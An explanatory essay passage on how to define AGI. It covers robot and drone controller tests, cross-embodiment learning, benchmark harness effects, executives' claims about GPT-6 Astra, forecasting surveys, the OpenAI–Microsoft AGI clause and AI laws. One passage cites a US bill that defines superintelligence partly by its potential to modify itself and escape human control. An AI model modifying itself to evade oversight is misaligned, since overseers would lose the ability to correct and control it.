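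Andon Labs and Anthropic then made a harder version with a drone, which had to find a particular person in an office and follow her. Andon Labs introduced this test, Drone-Bench, in *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*. The models write the drone's software instead of piloting it directly. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* divides the job into five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following her. Andon Labs tested 15 models on these parts in simulation and compared them with software that its staff had written with the help of coding agents.

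Claude Fable 5 did best. In its best runs it reached the standard of that software on four of the five parts, and got about 47 per cent of the way there on the fifth, the map. Averaged over repeated runs, it reached the standard on only three parts. On the real drone it detected and followed the person better than Andon Labs' own software, but because its map was faulty, it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

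The more lenient version of the hardware claim allows a system to build its own controller. Under that version, Project Fetch and Drone-Bench are the most encouraging results so far for a general language model. But they involve few machines, and nobody measured how long a person would need to learn to fly the same drone by hand.

### How one controller learns many bodies

Cross-embodiment learning starts with recordings of robots rather than a language model's general knowledge, although many systems now combine the two. This is difficult because robots differ in their joints and camera positions. One arm may have six joints and another seven, while a humanoid has dozens.

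1. People operate each robot by remote control, and a computer records what the cameras saw, the positions of the joints, the instruction and the command sent at each moment.
2. Engineers convert the inputs to one format. They resize the images and write the joint positions as a list of fixed length, with zeros in the places that a simpler robot doesn't use.
3. They do the same with the commands. One option is to describe only the movement of the gripper, using three numbers for position, three for rotation and one for opening and closing. Another is to make the list long enough for the most complicated robot and again fill unused places with zeros.
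4. They train one neural network on the mixed recordings to predict the next command. It can work out which robot it has from the images, the joint positions, a label or the effects of its recent commands.
5. To use the network, they convert its output back into commands for the robot in question, whose own software drives the motors.

In a simple version, training looks for the network that makes this total error as small as possible:

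E = Σ wᵣ × average of ‖mᵣ ⊙ (â − a)‖²

The sum runs over the robots r. The network's predicted command is â, and the recorded command is a. The list mᵣ contains ones and zeros and cancels the entries robot r doesn't use, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and wᵣ sets how much robot r's recordings count. Because one network is trained to reduce the error for all the robots, it can reuse what they have in common, such as what a cup looks like and the need to reach it before closing the gripper.

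Even in the shared format, "move 5 centimetres forward" can send two robots in different directions if their engineers defined "forward" differently. The network therefore still has to learn what each command does on each robot.

Google DeepMind and more than 20 laboratories made this approach popular in 2023 with Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. RT-1-X, a controller trained on the mixture, succeeded about 50 per cent more often on average than the methods that laboratories with small datasets had developed for their own robots. A larger model, RT-2-X, did about three times as well as its predecessor on skills recorded only on a different robot. The model-tracking site Codesota (2026) lists the open-source controller Octo among later systems built on the same data. The RT-X tests showed that skills could transfer between robots, but the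 robots tested were already in the training data.

### New rooms, new tasks and new bodies

A company can truthfully say that its controller "generalises" if it works in a new kitchen, on a new task or on a new robot. Only tests on a new robot provide direct evidence about hardware generality.

Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, trained its 2024 controller π0 on seven robot configurations and about 10,000 hours of recordings. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, credit the company's models with folding laundry and tidying in unfamiliar homes, which is rare. For harder tasks, such as unlocking a door with a key, the company collected more recordings of each task, under nine hours for most. The average success rate on these harder tasks was about 52 per cent. Rivière and Denain suspect that the robot had trained on the same locks shown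 in the videos, because it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole.

In 2025 Google DeepMind said that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could perform tasks on one robot after being trained on them only with another. The robots were two different pairs of arms and a humanoid, and the training data included all three. The result therefore extends RT-2-X's finding to robots whose bodies differ more.

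Skild AI makes the boldest claim about controlling new robot bodies. The company trains its controller in simulation on a huge variety of robots, and says the controller can then run robots it never trained on and adjust within a trial when a leg breaks or a wheel jams. The controller adjusts based on the effects of its recent commands, as a person does with an unfamiliar joystick. But this is the company's own account, and its demonstrations on unseen bodies mainly show walking and rolling.

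Older academic work provides evidence of immediate success in a simpler kind of task, navigation. In 2022, researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere trained one controller, GNM, on 60 hours of recordings from six robots and then used it on new robots, including a drone. This worked partly because GNM only chose the next point to head for, and each robot's own software moved the robot there.

| System | Robot absent from training? | When success came | Who reports it |
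|---|---|---|---|
| GNM (2022) | Yes, for navigation | At once | Its academic developers |
| RT-2-X (2023) | No, though the skill came from another robot | At once | Its developers |
| Physical Intelligence's models | No, though the homes were new | At once for laundry and tidying, after further training for harder tasks | The company, reviewed by Epoch AI |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | No, though the task came from another robot | At once | The company |
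| Skild AI's controller | Yes, mainly for walking and rolling | At once or within the same trial | The company |

Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that a system will work with new objects or in new places unless a demonstration shows it, and at least as much caution is warranted for a new body. None of the five systems has been shown to learn to operate a drone, a car and an excavator with about as much practice as a person needs. The closest results are for navigation, where a robot's software can handle most of the details of the body for the controller. A new hand on a new arm is harder because the controller has to learn how every finger moves and what happens when it touches something.

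### Why robots lag behind

The saying that Tan and Jaiswal repeated, that what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa, is known as Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so these feel effortless even though they take an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because we aren't very good at it.

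A skill's age plausibly affects how hard it is for computers to learn, but the supply of examples seems to matter more. Vision is ancient too, yet computers became good at recognising objects in the 2010s, once researchers had millions of labelled photographs. The internet holds vast amounts of text and pictures, while recording robot data usually requires a robot and a person to operate it. The chip company NVIDIA points out that a laboratory may have thousands of hours of data for one type of arm and almost none for a humanoid.

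A shortage of data is a problem only for a learner that needs a lot of it. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day reaches 10,000 waking hours before she is two and a half. By then she can pick up toys she has never seen, though she can't fold a shirt. Better learning methods might therefore help robots as much as more recordings would.

Reliability also explains much of the gap between videos and products. A robot that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of finishing a 20-step job without an error. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance is about 98 per cent. Robots can sometimes recover from a mistake, which improves these odds. Rivière and Denain report that warehouse picking robots exceed 99 per cent reliability, on tasks that take few steps and in places that companies can design around the robots. They rate furniture assembly as still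 at an early research stage because it takes many varied steps.

Cost further limits the use of robots. According to an Anthropic index that appears alongside *Project Pilot*, robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for just 0.3 per cent.

Poor hardware is a third explanation, but it can't be the whole problem for tasks that people have done through the robots by remote control, which is how most of the recordings in cross-embodiment training were made. Hands that can't feel might still be a serious handicap, but perhaps less than engineers expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's maker describes how a robot spread peanut butter by watching the knife bend and the bread give way, and judging the force from that. It worked far better than he had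 expected. He worries more about falls, because a humanoid losing its balance has to swing a leg out hard enough to hurt someone. He prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base.

Speed is the last explanation. Rivière and Denain say robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but don't think this is the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. Those longer hours only partly make up for the slower pace. A robot that is four times slower does five hours of human work in 20 hours, and it would have to be no more than 2.5 times slower to match an eight-hour shift. Speed matters less at home, where few people mind if the laundry takes all afternoon.

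Slow control is a bigger problem when the robot can fall. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot requires about 83 commands a second, while their language models could produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so they paused the simulation while each model chose its next command. Neither slowness nor worn gears could then explain a failure, but no model got the simulated humanoid to its feet. A smaller network trained specifically for walking can run in real time on the physical robot. For this task, at least, the language models lacked a learned skill, and faster chips or better motors would not have been enough.

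### A score for the model or for its harness?

A test without a robot shows how hard it is to separate a model's performance from the effect of its controls. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports two scores for the model on the same set of unfamiliar interactive games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a second harness that used OpenAI's own context management. Context management is the software that decides what a model keeps in view during a long task, for example by summarising earlier moves.

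Both scores came out on the same day, so the 37-point difference isn't progress over time. Both measure the model together with a harness, which it needs to see the game and make moves. The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, since everyone gets the same one, and that score is the more useful one for comparing models. The other score is a better guide to what Astra can do when its makers choose the interface. Both are useful for deciding whether to rely on Astra for a long task.

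The cursor that raised Mythos Preview's success from 6 to 32 per cent had a similar effect on a robot arm. But part of a robot's interface can itself supply a skill. Context management helps a model remember a game but leaves it to work out how to win, whereas a trained walking controller does the walking for the model. If a model steers a robot dog across a room, the tester has to decide whether "operating the robot" means choosing where it goes or moving its legs, and the answer could change a success into a failure.

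Testers can deal with this by running each model through several interfaces and letting people use the same ones. They should also record who made each part. Opus 4.7, for example, wrote the programs for the robot dog, but the dog's ability to walk came from its manufacturer.

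## What does the choice of definition change?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a real system that somewhat resembles the desk system. It works inside ordinary computer programs, can carry out long tasks with little help, and has no body of its own. Within days of the release, two well-known executives said that AGI was here. Anyone who thinks AGI must do physical work can reject that claim immediately, but most critics who rejected it gave other reasons.

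### Two announcements without a definition

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a launch-day briefing that Astra might come to mark the arrival of AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI did not formally make this claim in its launch materials.

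Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was less cautious and declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such declaration of the year. Huang has a commercial interest in the claim, because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with another 400,000 to come. He may still be right, but that interest is a reason to look for other evidence.

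AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman came closest in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the announcement. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. He thinks the real question is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He considers it a detail whether the system stores what it learns in its own parameters or in notes it writes for itself.

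This informal standard is about learning and doesn't mention movement. In the same interview, Brockman described an ability that resembles hardware generality on a small scale. He said Astra could use software through the screen, keyboard and mouse, as people do, so engineers no longer had to build a special connection to each program. People can usually work out how to use an accounting package they have never seen, and a model that can do the same has some generality across software. This could extend to machines that people control from a screen, such as a warehouse crane with a remote-control program, but not to a crane with levers.

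Other OpenAI executives seem to have been less sure that AGI had arrived. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a Chinese news article from three days after the launch, says OpenAI's leadership put progress towards AGI at 80 per cent and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. The 80 per cent figure means little without a list of what the remaining 20 per cent includes.

### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

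Since neither executive had named a test, AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed, mainly using results that OpenAI had reported. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and, with the help of tools, 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate a workflow with several steps.

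None of these results comes from a robot. AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models even for Turing's imitation game, which needs no robot. It also notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Similarly, a company that owns an excellent office assistant and an excellent robot controller doesn't have one system that can do both jobs unless one of them can use the other, as a language model can when it directs a trained walking controller.

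ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Taken literally, that includes bricklaying and operating an excavator. The efficiency requirement also sets the limit on practice that the hardware claim needs. But the abstract games of ARC-AGI-3 test only a small part of what the definition covers.

Astra did extremely well on that part. It took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, when run with the harness that used OpenAI's own context management. The human figures came from about 500 members of the public. But Astra's best run over the hidden set of games cost nearly $19,000, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

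ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Before Astra's launch, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Later results support that caution. By mid-November, according to ARC Prize, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.1 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.7 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 100 per cent. If such a score were enough, at least three companies would have built an AGI, even though none of these results would show that any of the systems could do a physical task such as picking up a cup.

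### The argument that AGI was already here

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks had argued seven months before Astra that existing language models were already AGIs. According to Johnson, they weighed the evidence in three increasingly demanding tiers. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the best models have reached the second tier, and that we hold almost no one to the standard of the third.

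Their main argument compares large language models (LLMs) with individual people. No one knows everything or can do every cognitive task, and people misremember and reason badly. They argue that if we still call such a person generally intelligent, we shouldn't deny that a machine is generally intelligent because it has the same failings. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". They apply the same reasoning to bodies, using Hawking as their example. They also say that speed and profitability may result from general intelligence but don't define it, and that greater autonomy doesn't make a system more intelligent.

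This is a good argument against requiring perfection, but a less convincing one for excusing several deficits at once. Hawking could hardly move, Henry Molaison couldn't form lasting memories of events, and many people are unreliable, yet all of them count as generally intelligent. A system with all three limitations might still not count, because each person had other abilities that made up for what was missing. Hawking, for instance, could go on learning for decades. A defender of Chen and his co-authors can answer that today's models also have abilities that make up for a great deal, such as expert knowledge of dozens of fields. The dispute is then about how to weigh strengths against weaknesses, and no single human example can settle that.

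In a reply titled *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus accuse Chen and his co-authors of changing the historical meaning of AGI. They say the term meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that success on well-known tests doesn't show this. Companies can train a model on a test, or on material that closely resembles it, and the model may then do badly when conditions change slightly.

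They also argue that the same answer can come from very different processes. Pigeons have learned to sort photographs, including new ones, by whether they contain people, but few would say that this shows flexible reasoning. In an experiment that the reply describes, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give firm answers.

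That experiment is good evidence of a difference in judgement, because a system that doesn't detect when it is guessing will eventually make a serious mistake. The broader point about processes is harder to accept as a test for AGI, since nobody has shown that only humanlike processes can produce flexible behaviour. The reply also came before Astra. Astra's success in games without instructions answers part of the objection about new situations, although those games are much more orderly than an office. Its low score on AutomationBench suggests that the objection about reliability still applies.

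The reply mentions neither robots nor physical tasks. This is slightly surprising, because it cites Legg and Hutter's definition, under which a new body counts as a new environment. Gubrud's 1997 use of the term also covered running mines and piloting airplanes, so a historical case against Chen and his co-authors could have included physical work.

When Huang made his statement in September, Marcus asked for a clear definition and convincing evidence, according to UNIAN's Ukrainian news report *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*. Marcus also pointed to the ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed. Huang had not offered a test for his claim, and these tasks provide one.

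### Four definitions and one model

The table applies four definitions to Astra. The last column shows how each would apply if Astra's makers gave it a robot and it did ordinary physical work well, but nothing else about it changed.

| Definition | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | What is in dispute | Would a capable robot body change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks: flexible, general competence like that of individual people | Yes, since they already accept earlier models | Whether their standard is too low | No |
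| Quattrociocchi and colleagues: robust, adaptable and self-directed competence | Not shown | Reliability, new situations, autonomy | Not by itself |
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous, and better than people at most economically valuable work | Not shown | Reliability, autonomy, and how much valuable work is physical | Perhaps |
| ARC Prize: able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not shown | Learning, and whether "any skill" includes physical skills | It would remove one obstacle |

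Under OpenAI's charter, the share of work that is physical matters only if Astra is good enough at the rest. Business Standard reads the charter as requiring both breadth and autonomy, and credits Astra with more progress towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor. But it failed more than a quarter of those tasks and more than half of those on AutomationBench, so it is not yet clear that it outperforms people at most desk work. Even if two-thirds of all work were non-physical, Astra would not yet clearly meet this definition.

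Three researchers whom Musser interviewed also disagreed without mentioning robots. Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because mastering language opened up an unlimited range of other tasks. He and Peter Norvig said so in a 2023 essay. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power. Ben Goertzel, who uses Astra, says it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself.

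Bodies therefore play a smaller part in the dispute about Astra than one might expect. The critics might still say that AGI needs a body, but someone who thinks a model is too unreliable at desk work has no need to add that it can't do physical work. If models become reliable and learn well from experience, these objections will weaken and the disagreement about physical work will probably become more important. LeCun was already asking about household robots in July.

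### When forecasters expect AGI

The same problem affects forecasts. Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts future events, has two well-known questions about AGI. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a median date of 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second. Both medians date from before the release of Astra.

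The "weakly general" definition doesn't require a physical body. It requires a single system that can pass a version of Turing's test in typed conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen.

The question about the first general system adds a physical task. The system must have "general robotic capabilities" and be able, "when equipped with appropriate actuators and when given human-readable instructions", to assemble a large scale model of a Ferrari racing car. Its makers can choose a suitable robot, so the system isn't penalised for the limitations of hands that someone else built. This requirement tests the task claim on one difficult task, but it doesn't test the hardware claim because the system could pass using only one pair of arms.

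A single successful demonstration would also be enough, which makes the condition easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose assembling the car took 300 steps, and a robot got each one right 99 per cent of the time but couldn't correct its mistakes. It would finish about 5 per cent of its attempts (0.99³⁰⁰). Such a robot would be too unreliable to sell, but if its makers tried 45 times, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

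It's tempting to say that robotics accounts for the four years between the two medians. But the second question is also harder in ways that have nothing to do with robots. Its Turing test lasts two hours, the judges try to catch the machine out, and they can send it images and audio as well as text. The system also has to meet high standards on a broad set of exam questions and on programming problems. Since it must meet every condition, its date is the latest of several dates:

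T = max(T_robot, T_conversation, T_exams, T_programming)

where each T is the date on which a unified system could first satisfy that condition. If robots could build the car in 2032 and a system could pass the long conversation test in 2031, with the other conditions met earlier, dropping the robot would bring the date forward by only one year. If the conversation test came last, dropping the robot would change nothing. (These dates are invented.) Given how badly language models control robot arms, robotics probably explains a good part of the gap, but the two medians can't show how much.

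The first date may also be late for reasons unrelated to ability. The exam condition requires that the system saw fewer than ten of the relevant exams in training, and a model that has read much of the internet has probably seen more. The video game condition limits practice time. Companies have little reason to build a system that meets these old conditions exactly, so the date is partly a prediction of when somebody will choose to build one. Such a delay narrows the gap between the two questions but isn't evidence about robots.

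In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with good records in forecasting) when a system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Although this definition excludes roofing and most nursing, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, at least 14 years later than the Metaculus date for a definition that requires a robot.

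Those dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, so the date by which she thought AGI more likely than not would be after 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. The difference from Metaculus may therefore partly reflect who answered. But "every" occupation and the 90th percentile are also very strict conditions, and a single occupation in which AI lagged could delay the date by years.

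*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that wording matters. It reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, by the same standard. As a group, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would reach the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116.

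Both questions include physical work, so the need for a body can't explain the 69-year difference. Logic doesn't explain it either, because an occupation consists largely of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Perhaps the word "occupation" made people think of the trust, coordination and responsibility that a job involves, or perhaps they hadn't thought about either question for long. Either way, a change of wording moved the answer by much more than the gap between the two Metaculus questions.

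| Question | Does it include physical work? | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | No | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Yes, assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | No, only mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every task | Yes | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Yes | 2116 |

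The two questions that exclude physical work have medians 22 years apart, so a headline that gives a date for AGI is hard to interpret without knowing which question was asked. A reader who wants to know when robots will do housework needs a forecast about housework, which the table doesn't include.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on what AGI meant. Under OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, its largest early backer, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

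At that time, OpenAI's only public definition was the one in its charter. It was a poor basis for a contract because OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI early, Microsoft would gain from delay, and they could argue for years about what "most economically valuable work" included. If they had measured work by wages, billions of dollars could have depended on whether teaching counted as physical work.

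A later agreement apparently avoided that argument by defining AGI in terms of profit. In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems *able* to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This definition neither requires nor excludes physical work. Construction robots could meet it, as could a program that only handled advertising, if they were able to generate that much profit.

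Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it measures something different. If a competitor cut its prices, the same system could become less profitable and so less likely to qualify as AGI. A highly capable system that OpenAI gave away might never qualify, although the test arguably required only the ability to make the money. The test protected the investors' returns, which was presumably its purpose, and it would be a mistake to read it as a theory of general intelligence.

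In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This made it harder for either company to decide the matter in its own favour. Microsoft (2025) said that the companies' revenue-sharing agreement would continue until the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's decision or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement didn't say whether the experts would consider robots, and in February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition was unchanged.

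Two months later, the link between AGI and these payments disappeared. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the wording the same way.

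When a reporter at the Astra briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman confirmed that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. Under the old contract terms, a formal declaration could have started a process with large financial consequences, and Microsoft's lawyers would have examined every word. By September, Brockman could say "we're there" without starting that process.

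### Laws and official agreements

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the term AGI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition neither requires nor excludes physical tasks, and it sets a much lower standard than matching people. Chatbots that almost nobody would call AGIs easily meet it, and so would the desk system.

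In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a rough test for applying the definition. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. A controller that produced only motor commands would fail this test even if it could operate every kind of robot. The guidelines are indicative, so regulators could still decide that such a controller was general enough. But officials thinking mainly of robots would probably have chosen a different test.

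California's 2025 law on frontier AI also relies on computation. It applies to broadly adaptable models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, regardless of their physical abilities. A company can count calculations to determine in advance whether the law applies to it, which no definition of AGI yet allows. But a more efficient method could produce a more capable system below the threshold, and robot controllers often use far less computation than large language models.

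The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines superintelligence. To meet the definition, an AI must be able to let a device or software operate by itself for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, and match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains. It must also have the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. "Device" could include robots, but because the performance standard is cognitive, a system could meet the definition without moving anything.

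The bill's definition is unusual because the word "match" includes systems that only equal people, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence has to exceed them greatly. The desk system isn't an ASI by the ordinary meaning, but it might be one under this bill if it could work alone for long periods and change its own program. That is reasonable for a law about risk, since a system could escape human control without being better than everyone at everything. However, a senator and a philosopher could use the word "superintelligence" in the same hearing and mean different machines.

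President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to reports that month by the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments concern how a company supervises its own work, so a company could appoint an auditor without deciding whether superintelligence includes physical work or whether any of its systems is close to it.

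The definition would matter much more if the accord's commitments began only once a company had built a superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI could then disagree about whether the accord covered a particular kind of model, as OpenAI and Microsoft might have disagreed about AGI. If the definition also required physical skill, a company could avoid its duties by never connecting its model to a robot, even if the model could already break into computer systems.
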